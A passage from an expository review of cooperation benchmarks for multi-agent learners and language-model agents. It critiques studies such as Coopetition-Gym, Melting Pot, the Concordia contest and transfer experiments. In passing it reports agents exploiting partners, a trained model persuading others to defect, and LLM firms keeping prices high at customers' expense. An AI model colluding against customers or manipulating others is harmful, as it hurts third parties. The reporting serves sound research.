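Pant and Yu compare the best independent learner with the best pooling algorithm, and in 11 of the 20 environments, which type leads depends on whether the reward is private or integrated. In their App Store environment, the best independent learner leads by 8.1% under private reward but trails by 1.7% under integrated reward and by 3.5% under cooperative reward.

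The direction of the eleven changes is more informative than their number, because luck alone would change the leader in about half of all the environments if the two types were equally good. In nine of the eleven, independent learners led under private reward and pooling algorithms led under integrated reward. If both directions were equally likely, at least nine of the eleven changes would go this way about 3% of the time, and at least nine would go the same way, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

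Pant and Yu's report is inconsistent about these directions. They begin their chapter on the changes by saying that pooling algorithms do best under private reward and that independent learners do best in some environments under integrated reward. The App Store result and the pattern in most of the eleven environments are the reverse.

Their summary by tier, mentioned earlier, also conflicts with their results. It puts independent learners level or ahead in the trust and reciprocity tiers, and pooling algorithms ahead in the other two. The results under integrated reward are different:

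| Tier | Best independent learner compared with best pooling algorithm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | −4.8% | −6.7% to −2.8% |
| Trust | +7.7% | +2.8% to +13.1% |
| Collective action | +11.8% | +6.6% to +19.4% |
| Reciprocity | −2.9% | −6.8% to +1.5% |

The numbers are more reliable than the summary. They contradict it for collective action, although ApacheProject dominates that average. In the reciprocity tier, neither type clearly leads, so these results don't support the explanation that pooled training destabilises reciprocal play.

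Comparing the same algorithm's returns under different rewards creates another problem. To measure how much a result depends on the weights on partners' payoffs, Pant and Yu calculate

(return under integrated reward − return under private reward) / return under integrated reward.

The median is 59.7% in the collective-action tier and 24.2% in the trust tier. The paper interprets high values as a sign that the learned policies depend on the reward. But the measure can be high even if behaviour does not change. Suppose four players contribute everything under both rewards. As calculated earlier, each player's return per round is 89.6 if the reward gives each partner's payoff a weight of 0.6, and 32 if it counts only the player's own payoff. The measure is then 64%.

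More generally, if n agents earn equal payoffs, behave identically under both rewards and give each partner a weight of D, the measure equals

(n − 1)D / (1 + (n − 1)D).

With full weight on partners, this is 1 − 1/n. Pant and Yu report that, in the collective-action tier, their measure grows with the number of agents in roughly this way. The pattern may therefore come from the arithmetic of the reward rather than from anything the agents learned. Comparing the agents' actions, or scoring both sets of agents by their payoffs, would distinguish the two explanations.

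When rankings differ between the three reward settings, averaging them would hide the disagreement. The ranking from the setting closest to a user's own application is more useful. For example, a company whose agents will serve separate customers would learn more from the ranking under private rewards than from the one under cooperative rewards.

### How partners change the ranking

In a social dilemma, an agent's payoff depends on its partners, so the choice of partners is part of the test. The returns Pant and Yu report are self-play results, because all the agents in a training run use the same algorithm.

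Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in every combination in four social dilemmas. They argue that an agent's performance in such games can only be measured relative to a population. One of their scores is an average over all combinations, which treats each model as equally common. Another is a model's payoff against the final population of a simulation in which users switch to more successful models. All models start with equal shares, and in each of 1,000 steps the models that earn more than average become more common.

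They also used deviation ratings, a method that Luke Marris and colleagues developed in 2025 for games where players' interests only partly conflict. In this method, choosing a model is a move in a larger game, and a model's rating is based on what a player would gain or lose by switching to it when the other choices are in equilibrium.

The table gives results for games in which players could first vote on a contract that transfers payoffs between them based on their actions.

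| Model | Score with equal shares | Score against the final population | Average rank by deviation ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 1.14 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 1.06 | 0.98 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.37 | 4.8 |

Claude ranks fifth when all models are equally common and fourth against the final population. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude was sometimes too generous to Qwen and GPT-4o, which occasionally defected, and that this mattered less once those models had become rare. However, Claude's and Qwen's scores with equal shares are both very uncertain. The change was larger in the public goods game with contracts, where Qwen fell from second-best to second-worst.

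The population also affects conclusions about the games. When the models could play the same partner repeatedly, the average score was 0.59 with equal shares and 0.99 in the final population. Without repetition or any other aid to cooperation, the average was 0.07 with equal shares and 0.02 in the final population. Equal shares are a reasonable assumption for an agent that will meet many kinds of partner. The final population is more relevant if users can easily replace agents that earn little.

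### Melting Pot's fixed partners

Scores from different research groups are hard to compare if each group chooses its own partners. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* by training a fixed set of partners, the background population, for each test. Developers may train their agents in the game as much as they like, but never with these partners. The first version of Melting Pot had more than 80 tests, based on 21 games.

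The agents under test are the focal population, and the main score is their average return. In some tests they outnumber the background agents, which shows whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In others they are the minority and have to adapt to how the background agents behave. A third kind of test fills every position with copies of one agent to see what happens when everyone behaves that way.

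These tests exposed weaknesses that self-play had hidden. Leibo and colleagues trained three algorithms on each agent's own reward and again on a reward shared by the group. In the Stag Hunt, two of the algorithms scored about the same in self-play under both rewards. With unfamiliar partners, the versions trained on the shared reward scored closer to random play. They had trained only with cooperators and had not learned to protect themselves from defectors. But in Clean Up, only agents trained on the shared reward did significantly better than random play.

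In a game about chemical reactions, one algorithm did well in self-play and with strangers but poorly when copies of a single agent filled every position. Some of its agents had specialised and relied on others to do the rest of the work.

The focal population's average return doesn't include its partners' returns, so an agent can raise its score by exploiting them. Leibo and colleagues suggest also reporting the background population's average return. This background average was usually higher when the focal agents had trained on the shared reward. A low score for an agent trained this way may mean that it was easy to exploit and its partners benefited.

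Melting Pot gives the worst agent in each test a 0 and the best a 1, so adding a stronger agent can lower the other agents' scores. The comparison includes a random agent, which usually scores lowest, and an "exploiter" trained directly on that test, which usually scores highest. In Clean Up and one of the harvesting games, which require cooperation, the exploiters did poorly because they trained only on their own reward. A score of 1 in those games means only that no other tested agent did better.

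Fixed partners make results comparable, but the ranking still depends on which partners the designers chose. If the designers later add stronger partners, as Leibo and colleagues planned, old and new scores can't be compared. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the division into focal and background populations. The Concordia contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference moved to language models and social dilemmas described in words.

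Some Melting Pot results come from experiments that did not test agents with unfamiliar partners. In *CoDreamer* (2024), agents trained and were scored in the original games, without the background populations. The experiments also replaced individual rewards with the group's total, which removes any conflict between the agents. The paper states both choices, but readers who see only "Melting Pot" in a table of results could easily assume that the agents had cooperated with strangers.

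### An audit with fixed actions

Two policies can have the same score but respond differently to a partner that defects. Pant and Yu present their behavioural audit as a way to find such differences. In its static part, all agents cooperate at the same fixed level, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. At four of these levels, one agent then halves its contribution. The result counts as exploitative if that agent gains and the others lose.

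The trained policies never choose an action in this procedure. Pant and Yu acknowledge that all the policies they tested got the same results in each environment, and that the audit describes the environment. This contradicts their claim elsewhere that the audit can distinguish algorithms with similar returns.

The payoff formulas alone can produce such results. In a linear public goods game, halving a contribution is exploitative at every contribution level. In a single round of four-agent team production, halving effort lowers the agent's own payoff when everyone works at 20%, 40% or 60%. At 80%, it raises the agent's payoff by about half a unit and lowers each partner's by about 19. These effects are useful for understanding the dilemma, but they are the same for every algorithm.

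The second part of the audit changes one agent's behaviour during a run, while its partners keep contributing 50%. Pant and Yu ran 504 tests in which the agent switched to defection in the second half, and found no exploitation. They conclude that trained policies do not exploit such opportunities, but these tests did not use any trained policies either.

This result is surprising even as a description of the environments. In an ordinary public goods game, an agent that stops contributing gains at its partners' expense. The suite contains such a game, so the audit may have used a reward that already counts partners' losses, or the rules for trust and loyalty may outweigh the gain. Repeating the tests with private payoffs would help distinguish these explanations.

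To audit a policy, researchers have to run it and observe its responses. Willis and colleagues did this with strategies that language models had written as code. They considered a game with four players and seven rounds, in which each strategy's input is the number of other players who cooperated in each previous round. This gives 5,461 possible histories. They ran each strategy 30 times on every history and recorded how often it cooperated.

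The models were asked for some strategies that put the group first and others that put the agent first. In the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's group-minded strategies cooperated after 68% of the histories and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's after 39%. On average, Gemini's were closest to a rule that cooperates only if all three other players cooperated in the previous round, while Claude's were closer to a rule that cooperates if at least one did. In self-play, groups that start by cooperating would behave identically under either rule, but adding one defector would be enough to stop cooperation under the stricter rule.

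An average over all histories can mislead too. Three-quarters of the 5,461 histories lead up to the seventh round, so the average mostly reflects how strategies behave at the end of the game. It also gives histories that rarely occur the same weight as common ones. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated after only 14% of histories, but groups of only these strategies still earned good payoffs in the public goods game.

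Agents in Coopetition-Gym choose actions from a continuous range, so nobody can test how they respond to every history. Researchers could instead pair each agent with a few scripted partners, such as one that cooperates for 50 rounds, defects for five and then cooperates again. If they convert the agent's responses to the index defined above, they can compare how strongly it retaliates in different games and whether it forgives.

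### Failed runs and random seeds

Pant and Yu exclude runs that broke down numerically from their averages. This can change which environments and algorithms a comparison covers. The three related algorithms failed in every ApacheProject run under integrated reward but succeeded in 35 of 39 under private reward, so ApacheProject can count towards their averages only under private reward. Without ApacheProject, even ISAC's tier average would fall from 1.27 million to about 206,000.

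Pant and Yu also report that every run in the main study ended with the status "success", but this means only that training reached its last step, so it includes runs without a valid score. The share of recorded returns that are valid numbers is a more useful measure. Benchmark reports should include the failure rate next to the average for runs with valid scores.

The number of random seeds, which set the starting conditions of each run, can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. All four failures under private reward occurred with seeds that Pant and Yu added after the original seven. In PlatformEcosystem, adding these seeds lowered the average returns of four algorithms by 59% to 93%.

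For two of those algorithms, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the returns form a single cluster. Some runs earned around 3,000 and others more than 40,000, so the average described neither group. Part of this separation may be due to the test combining runs under rewards with different scales. A plot of every run, with a separate panel for each reward, would show how much.

Training length also has to match. Under private reward in ApacheProject, two of the algorithms that had failed under integrated reward earned about 210,000 after 600,000 training steps and about 643,000 after a million steps. Someone comparing results from different training lengths could easily mistake extra training for a better algorithm.

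## Does cooperation learned in one environment carry over to others?

Transfer means that an agent trains in one environment and then behaves well in another without further training. Claiming transfer is stronger than the claim about reference environments, which requires only that results agree when algorithms train afresh in each environment. An algorithm could learn to cooperate in all five of Coopetition-Gym's trust games and still produce agents that can each play only one of them.

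What transfer shows depends on what the researchers change between training and test.

| What changes | Example | What success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | A cook works with a stranger | The agent does not depend on its old partner's habits |
| Layout | The pots and counters move | The agent has not memorised a route |
| Story | Vaccine sharing becomes a trade dispute with the same payoffs | The agent does not depend on the wording |
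| Payoffs | Contributing becomes more expensive | The agent responds to incentives |
| Mechanism | Contributing to a pool becomes returning favours | The ability extends beyond one kind of cooperation |

Most of the evidence is about transfer to new partners, layouts and stories. Fewer studies test transfer across mechanisms, although anyone who generalises from a whole suite relies on such tests.

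### What a transfer claim needs

Suppose researchers train a language model on a prisoner's dilemma, and it then contributes 80% of its endowment in a public goods game. This is not yet evidence of transfer, because the model might have contributed just as much before this training. Researchers therefore need to test the original model in the public goods game, as well as a copy that had the same amount of training on something unrelated, since any extra training can change how a model answers.

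In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B on cooperative arguments from a team game and another on general reasoning problems, then tested teams of five identical agents on versions of the game with new stories. Untrained teams cooperated in 24.8% of rounds, teams with general training in 31%, and teams with cooperative training in 95.6%. Extra training of any kind thus accounts for about 6 of the roughly 71 percentage points gained, and the cooperative content for the other 65.

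A transfer test should also include a game in which cooperating is a mistake. For example, researchers can lower the multiplier in the four-player public goods game from 1.6 to 0.8. A player who contributes 20 tokens then gets 4 back and gives each of the others 4, so the contributor loses 16 and the group loses 4. Selfish agents and agents that care about the group should both contribute nothing, but an agent that has only learned to pick the generous-looking option will contribute anyway.

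### New partners in new kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) asked whether practice in many environments can prepare agents for new partners. Their agents practised Overcooked only with copies of themselves, but in constantly changing kitchens. A program made each kitchen by taking the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and placing the pots, ingredients, plates and serving counters at random. It never reproduced a standard kitchen, so the researchers could use those five as tests.

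The comparison agents each trained in a single kitchen. Some used fictitious co-play, in which an agent practises with partners at different stages of training. Others used E3T, which makes the practice partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions. The agents trained in changing kitchens scored higher with new partners in the standard kitchens than any of the comparison agents, even though the comparison agents had trained there. In 100 more kitchens from the generator, the agents trained with either fictitious co-play or E3T scored zero.

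The zero scores are strong evidence that training in one kitchen produces narrow agents. The other agents succeeded in a narrower range of settings than "new environments" suggests, because the test kitchens had the same walls, recipe and rules as the training kitchens. The results provide no evidence about social dilemmas, because neither cook in Overcooked has a reason to free-ride.

Training in varied kitchens may help agents work with new partners mainly because the agents see more situations. Gessler and colleagues found that unfamiliar kitchen states explain much of why agents fail with new partners in Overcooked. An agent that has practised everywhere in a kitchen can cope when its partner takes an unexpected route, even if it understands nothing about partners.

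Results from a smaller game suggest that this kind of training works less well when agents have more conventions to choose from. In the game, two agents are rewarded for standing on different green squares. After practice with random positions, agents reached 0.93 of the maximum reward with new partners in an arrangement they had not seen. Jha and colleagues then added a pair of pink squares that gave the same reward, so the agents also had to agree on a colour. The score fell to 0.40, a loss of more than half, though Jha and colleagues call the reduction slight.

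The researchers also recruited 80 people to play with the agents in two standard kitchens. The agents trained in changing kitchens scored higher than those trained with fictitious co-play, but lower than the E3T agents, which had trained in the test kitchen. People still rated the agents trained in changing kitchens as better partners and collided with them less often.

### Varying partners and environments together

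When Jha and colleagues also combined changing kitchens with E3T's unpredictable partners, the average score in the standard kitchens dropped from 131 to 28. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, had more success with two-stage training. They first trained a set of partners across many environments and kept copies from early, middle and late in training. They then trained a new agent with these partners, again across many environments. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does.

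One study tested agents in a foraging game where both players must reach the same goal. It tested every combination of familiar or new partners and familiar or new goal locations, to separate transfer to new partners from transfer to new environments. Agents trained in one environment failed when the goals moved. Agents trained by the method of Jha and colleagues coped with new locations but did worse with new partners. When both the partner and the locations were new, they earned about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

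In Overcooked, 73 people played with six types of agent in two standard kitchens. The new agents scored highest, although four of the other five types had trained in those kitchens. This is good evidence of transfer to new partners and layouts at once. However, Zhang and colleagues did not include E3T, which had beaten training in changing kitchens in the earlier experiment with people.

Varied partners explain at most part of this result. Scores with new partners fell clearly when the researchers removed the prediction of the next state. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, the new method's partners averaged 0.30, compared with 0.31 to 0.43 for the other methods that used sets of partners, so its advantage over those methods can't come from greater partner variety in any one kitchen.

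The agents' behaviour is more direct evidence that they responded to their partners. In one situation, an agent holding an onion could complete a nearly full pot or start on a closer one. With a skilled partner, it usually chose the closer pot, which the partner could help fill. With a poorly trained partner, it more often completed the nearly full pot, which ensured at least one soup.

### From one matrix game to another

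In *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026), Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues trained 49 small language models separately on each of 15 games and tested them on the other 14. The prompts gave the payoffs but not the game's name, and labelled the actions with random letters. The models learned to match the probabilities with which an equilibrium strategy chooses each action. The researchers measured transfer by how much training on one game reduced a model's error in another.

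The pairing of training game and test game accounted for 77.1% of the variation in transfer, and the choice of model for only 2.8%. Training on the Prisoner's Dilemma greatly improved play in two games called Deadlock and Compromise but did not transfer meaningfully to a game called Harmony. The table shows a player's payoffs in an example of each game.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the player cooperates | Only the player defects | Both defect | Best action |
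|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Defect |
| Deadlock | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | Defect |
| Compromise | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | Defect |
| Harmony | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Cooperate |

In each of these games, one action is best whatever the partner does. A model that had learned to compare its own payoffs and pick the better action would also have succeeded in Harmony. The models seem to have learned something narrower. If they could see their partners' payoffs, they might have learned a rule such as "never end up behind the partner", which means defecting in all four games.

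Some of the measured transfer may come from models learning to hedge. Pure Coordination, in which two players do best by choosing the same action, was one of the three most useful training games. Its target is always an even split between the two actions, so a model can learn it without using the payoffs. An even split is also a fairly safe answer in other games. When only one of two actions is correct, it gives an error of 0.25, while a confident guess gives an error of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5.

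Matching an equilibrium is also different from cooperating. For the Stag Hunt, Caiata and colleagues chose the equilibrium in which players randomise as the target. Suppose each player gets 4 if both hunt stag. A player who hunts hare gets 3 if the partner hunts stag and 2 if not, and a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. The target is then to hunt stag 67% of the time. If the reward for hunting stag together doubles to 8, the target falls to 29%, so a model would improve its score by cooperating less when cooperation is worth more.

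Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, rewarded a language model for following moral principles in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some of the strategies it learned carried over to several other matrix games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar for this to prove generalisation. The results for Deadlock and Harmony support this objection, because they show how much the outcome can depend on the choice of test games.

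*Pedagogical Games* tested transfer to environments less like the training games. Models trained only on numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments, but only if the training used repeated public goods games. The other training games serve as controls, so extra training alone is unlikely to explain the effect. An agent can also cause less harm by doing less, so studies should report a measure of useful work alongside a result like this.

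### When cooperating harms someone else

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o on choices in economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. One version's examples followed self-interest, while the other's balanced self-interest with a Kantian concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Because the training was otherwise similar, each version is a useful control for the other.

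The researchers then had the agents set prices in a market with two firms, where cooperation means keeping prices high at the customers' expense. When the prompt encouraged cooperation, the original GPT-4o set prices close to the monopoly level, the selfish version charged less, and the moral version charged the least. When the prompt stressed competition, the selfish version charged the Nash equilibrium price and the moral version charged far less.

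The moral version would have kept prices high if it had learned a habit of cooperating with the other player, so the training evidently produced something else. The preferences in the training examples don't explain the low prices either. A firm that considers what would happen if both firms charged its price, and counts only the firms' profits, should favour the monopoly price. The model may instead have learned a broader association between moral reasoning and treating customers fairly. The training clearly affected behaviour in the new setting, but the preference that Lu and colleagues specified may not have transferred.

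### From team votes to trading

Hsing and colleagues tested a larger change of environment. In their training game, the Red-Black Game, two teams of five play ten rounds. In each round, team members discuss whether to cooperate and then vote. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. In three of the rounds, points are multiplied by three, five and ten respectively.

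Another language model, Kimi-K2, wrote the training examples. Every example ends with a vote to cooperate, even when the other team has just exploited the speaker's team. In stories not used in training, adding one trained agent to four untrained teammates raised the team's cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2%.

According to the paper's appendix, the opposing team in the main experiments always defects. A team that always defects against it loses 75 points over the game, while a team that always cooperates loses 150 and gives its opponent 150. Cooperating raises the combined total from −150 to 0, so it makes sense for agents that count both teams' points equally, but agents that play for their own team do better by defecting. The high cooperation rate shows that the agents learned to cooperate and persuade regardless of what the other team does, which was the aim of the training, but not that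 they can recognise when cooperation will be mutual.

(Hsing and colleagues must have used a different opponent in at least some experiments. They report a combined total of zero for teams that cooperated in half of the rounds, which is impossible if the opponent always defects.)

They then put the trained model into Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents gather sugar and spice, need both to survive, and can trade with their neighbours. After agreeing to a trade, each agent can keep its promise or cheat. They prompted every agent to exploit others.

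| Measure | All agents untrained | All agents trained |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trades | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Agents that avoided starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan, in time steps | 44.3 | 72.4 |

Public debate and private bargaining differ substantially, so similarity between the environments probably doesn't explain this success. A habit of cooperating still could. Most agents in Sugarscape need what others have, and every partner in the trained population had the same training, so an agent that accepted every reasonable offer and kept every promise would do well without judging whom to trust. Hsing and colleagues don't report Sugarscape results for the copy trained on general reasoning, so the effect of the cooperative content there is uncertain.

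Mixed populations are a harder test. Hsing and colleagues placed trained agents with altruistic prompts among untrained agents with neutral prompts. Trades between the two groups succeeded 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% for trades between two untrained agents, which is about the same as the 35% in a population without trained agents. But when half the population was trained, the rate among untrained agents late in the simulation was 55%, compared with 18% without trained agents. The altruistic prompts may account for part of these effects.

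The agents' influence on others also carried over to a public goods game. As the number of trained players rose from zero to four, the untrained players' average contribution rose from 58.5 to 73.4. But persuasion can also spread defection. When Hsing and colleagues trained an agent on arguments for defecting and placed it among untrained Llama agents, cooperation in the Red-Black Game fell from 62% to 13%.

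### Where agents failed in the Concordia contest

The Concordia contest changed both the partners and the details of the story. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe entries from 25 teams. All the agents used the same language model, Gemma 2 9B, and each team wrote the code that managed its agent's memory and prompts. The teams developed their agents in five types of situation:

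- contestants on a reality show play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma
- friends choose which pub to visit
- merchants haggle over fruit
- workers decide whether to strike
- villages negotiate a defensive alliance.

The 14 test scenarios were of the same five types but had different places, times, group sizes and partners, and some of the partners were uncooperative. Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Several participants reported much higher scores during development, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to the scenarios they could see.

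Before the contest, the organisers labelled each type of situation with the abilities it should require. The labels for persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed most from the baseline in persuasion, while the weakest agents were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

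Smith and colleagues take these results as a sign that the contest measures the intended abilities. Labelling in advance prevents organisers from choosing labels to fit the results, but some labels belong to only one type of situation. "Coordination" applies only to the choice of pub and "convention following" only to the reality show, so anything else that made those situations difficult would produce the same result. A better test would use pairs of scenarios that differ in a single demand, such as haggling with a merchant who accepts any fair price and haggling with one who needs persuading.

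In the records of play, some agents also lost track of their goals, and the model sometimes produced text unrelated to the scenario. Some low scores may therefore reflect a weak language model more than poor social skills. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so the contest provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Ability, habit or similarity

An agent may succeed in a new game because it understands when cooperation is worthwhile, because it always chooses the cooperative-looking action, or because the game closely resembles the games it was trained on. Two tests together can separate these explanations.

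| Explanation | New kind of game, cooperation pays | Game resembles the training, cooperation is wasteful |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Cooperates | Stops cooperating |
| Habit of cooperating | Cooperates | Keeps cooperating |
| Similarity to the training | Plays poorly | Keeps cooperating |

The public goods game with a multiplier of 0.8 is suitable for the right-hand column because contributing is wrong for both selfish and unselfish agents. An opponent that always defects is less suitable because, as the Red-Black Game shows, cooperating with it may still be right for an agent that values the opponent's points as much as its own.

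The published experiments cover only parts of this table. The trained agents did well in Sugarscape, which belongs in the middle column, but Hsing and colleagues report no test for the right-hand column. The move from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Harmony resembles the right-hand column in reverse. The models had learned to defect and did not adjust when cooperation became the better choice.

Researchers can also measure how similar two games are and check whether that predicts transfer. Caiata and colleagues describe each game with two numbers: how evenly the equilibrium strategy splits its choices between actions, and how much the best action depends on what the partner does. These numbers predicted transfer to games left out of the analysis better than a model that gave each game its own average effect. However, both numbers are zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma and for Harmony, so a useful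 measure of similarity between cooperation games also has to include which action is best.

### Do people cooperate consistently across games?

In 2014, Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand published an analysis of thousands of decisions by more than 1,400 people. Those who cooperated more in one game tended to cooperate more in others, and the correlations were about as strong when the decisions were made an average of 124 days apart. The researchers called this tendency the "cooperative phenotype". People who cooperated more were no more likely, however, to punish others for breaking norms. If the same is true of artificial agents, a suite that averages contributions and punishment into one cooperation score will combine two separate traits.

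Later studies raised doubts about what such correlations mean. In 2016, Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues reported that many people match the contributions of their group even when the other players are computers, which can't benefit. People who misunderstand one game this way may also misunderstand the next, which would produce a correlation between games even if the players had no general concern for others. In 2019, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez found that behaviour in such games explained little of how the same people behaved in the field.

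Correlations show that some people cooperate more than others in several games, but they don't show transfer, where experience in one game changes behaviour in the next. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) ran an experiment that more closely parallels training an agent. People first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas that either supported cooperation or made it unprofitable, and then played one-off games. Those who came from the supportive games were more generous afterwards, so people, too, can carry over a habit to games where it no longer earns them anything.

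### What a failed transfer implies

If an agent does badly in a new environment, its training may have been too narrow, or the two environments may require different abilities. Before choosing between these explanations, researchers should train an agent directly in the new environment. If that agent fails too, the task may be too hard or impossible. For example, recovery in RecoveryRace-v0 would be impossible under its printed rules.

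Comparing agents with different training can help identify why cooperation fails to transfer. In the 100 generated kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero, but agents trained in many kitchens did well. The kitchens evidently shared something that agents could learn, so the single-kitchen agents had learned too narrowly.

The failures to transfer between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony are harder to interpret, because they could come from the games or from the training. The choice of model made little difference to transfer, which might suggest that the games require different abilities, but all 49 models were small and had the same kind of training on one game at a time. A model trained on both games might learn to compare payoffs, which would work well in each. If that model then succeeded in other games with a single best action, the earlier failures would point to a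 problem with the training rather than with the pairing of games.

The same approach could test whether a suite's tiers group environments that share a mechanism. Coopetition-Gym's 20 environments form 380 ordered pairs of different training and test environments, and 80 of these pairs are within a single tier. If the tiers reflect shared mechanisms, agents should transfer better in these 80 pairs than in the other 300, at least where the two environments have compatible observations and numbers of agents.

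If an agent fails to transfer between environments in the same tier, evaluators would need to check whether the rules explain the failure. For example, an agent trained in TrustDilemma-v0 might do badly in CooperativeNegotiation-v0 only because of the penalty, described earlier, for investing more than agreed. Its poor performance would then be weak evidence that it cannot build trust.

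## Do scores in simple games predict cooperation in realistic work?

Companies could save money if a few rounds of simple games predicted how well several copies of a language model would analyse data or write software together. To test this, researchers measure how each model plays the games and how well teams of the same model work, then check whether the two are related. Unlike the studies of transfer, these tests involve no training on the games.

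Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, conclude that a model's behaviour in games predicts how good its teams' scientific reports are, even after accounting for the model's size and general ability. The paper's first version, from April 2026, covers 35 open-weight models, and a later version covers 41.

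### The six games

In each game, ten copies of one model play in two groups of five.

| Game | What each player decides | Best choice for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Effort from 0 to 10; a player earns twice the lowest effort of all ten, minus its own effort | 10 |
| Common pool | How much to take (0 to 10) from a pool of 100; the remainder triples and all ten share it | 0 |
| Common pool with sanctions | The same, but players can then pay 1 to cost a member of their own group 2 | 0 |
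| Collective risk | How much to contribute in each of ten rounds; if the total is below 100, everyone has a 50% risk of losing their savings | 1 per round |
| O-ring production | How much to withdraw (0 to 10) from a shared pool for one's own work; the efforts in a group multiply | 6 |
| Public goods | How to divide 10 tokens between oneself, one's group and all ten players | All to the group |

The common-pool game is a social dilemma. Each player earns 30 if nobody takes anything and 10 if everyone takes the maximum, but a lone taker earns 37. The public goods game is also a dilemma, because a token in the group's pool returns only 0.4 to its contributor. The weakest-link, collective-risk and O-ring games are closer to a Stag Hunt, because if everyone makes the best choice in the table, no player gains by switching to another choice.

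Some details of the games are inconsistent. Kumar and colleagues put the fair share in the collective-risk game at 1.25 per round, which would be right for eight players. The standard instructions for the public goods game also give the agents' group size as eight.

A model's profile, its average choice in each game, can be misleading. Several small models chose numbers close to 10 in the weakest-link game, where that is the best choice, in the common-pool game, where it is the most selfish, and in the collective-risk game, where it is wasteful. A high effort score in the weakest-link game may therefore reflect a preference for high numbers.

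### The research teams

Kumar and colleagues then had each model write scientific reports on artificial datasets with known answers. The four tasks concerned animal populations, faulty sensor readings, medical biomarkers and natural resource mapping. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence. The first prepared the data, the second built a statistical model, the third evaluated it, and the fourth wrote the report. The teams shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10, which paid for the text they read and wrote.

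Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the reports on three outcomes:

- accuracy, or whether the report found the true patterns in the data
- quality, which covers sound methods and specific results
- completion, or how many of seven required sections had real content.

The researchers used a regression to predict each outcome from all six game behaviours together. They controlled for working conditions, model size, whether the model was a reasoning variant, and scores on knowledge and instruction-following tests. The later version also controls for scores on a mathematics test. The regression allows for the uncertainty in each game average that comes from the limited number of simulations.

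The table shows how much an outcome changes, in points on a 100-point scale, when a game behaviour is one standard deviation higher and everything else stays the same. Brackets mark estimates whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Behaviour | Accuracy, first version | Accuracy, later | Quality, first version | Quality, later | Completion, first version | Completion, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
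| Weakest-link effort | +4.8 | +1.9 | +9.1 | −3.9 | +15.0 | −9.6 |
| O-ring withdrawal | −0.8 | −2.3 | −14.6 | −16.2 | −21.6 | −23.2 |
| Common-pool extraction | (−2.2) | −6.5 | +82.7 | +65.1 | +74.8 | (+4.3) |
| Extraction with sanctions | (−0.6) | +2.0 | −63.2 | −52.0 | −57.8 | +31.1 |
| Public goods, group pool | −4.1 | −5.2 | +32.1 | +15.1 | (+0.1) | −26.8 |
| Collective-risk contribution | (0.0) | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.3 | (−0.4) | −2.3 |

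In the first version, models that chose high effort in the weakest-link game wrote better reports by all three measures, which became one of the study's main conclusions. In the later version, the same behaviour predicts lower quality and completion. The relationship between extraction under sanctions and completion also reversed. Only O-ring withdrawal predicts every outcome in the same direction in both versions.

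The later version added six newer models, the mathematics control and more than twice as many experimental conditions, and any of these could explain the reversals. A company that chose a model in April by its weakest-link effort might have chosen badly, according to the later results.

The large figures for the two common-pool games should also be read with caution. Models that take a lot in one game probably take a lot in the other, and a regression often gives two such similar predictors large effects in opposite directions. In the first version, a model that took one standard deviation more in both games would have a predicted quality score only 19.5 points higher (82.7 minus 63.2). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the important factor is whether a model restrains itself when others can punish it. They could test this by using the change in how much a model takes between the two games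 as a single predictor.

### How much 41 models can establish

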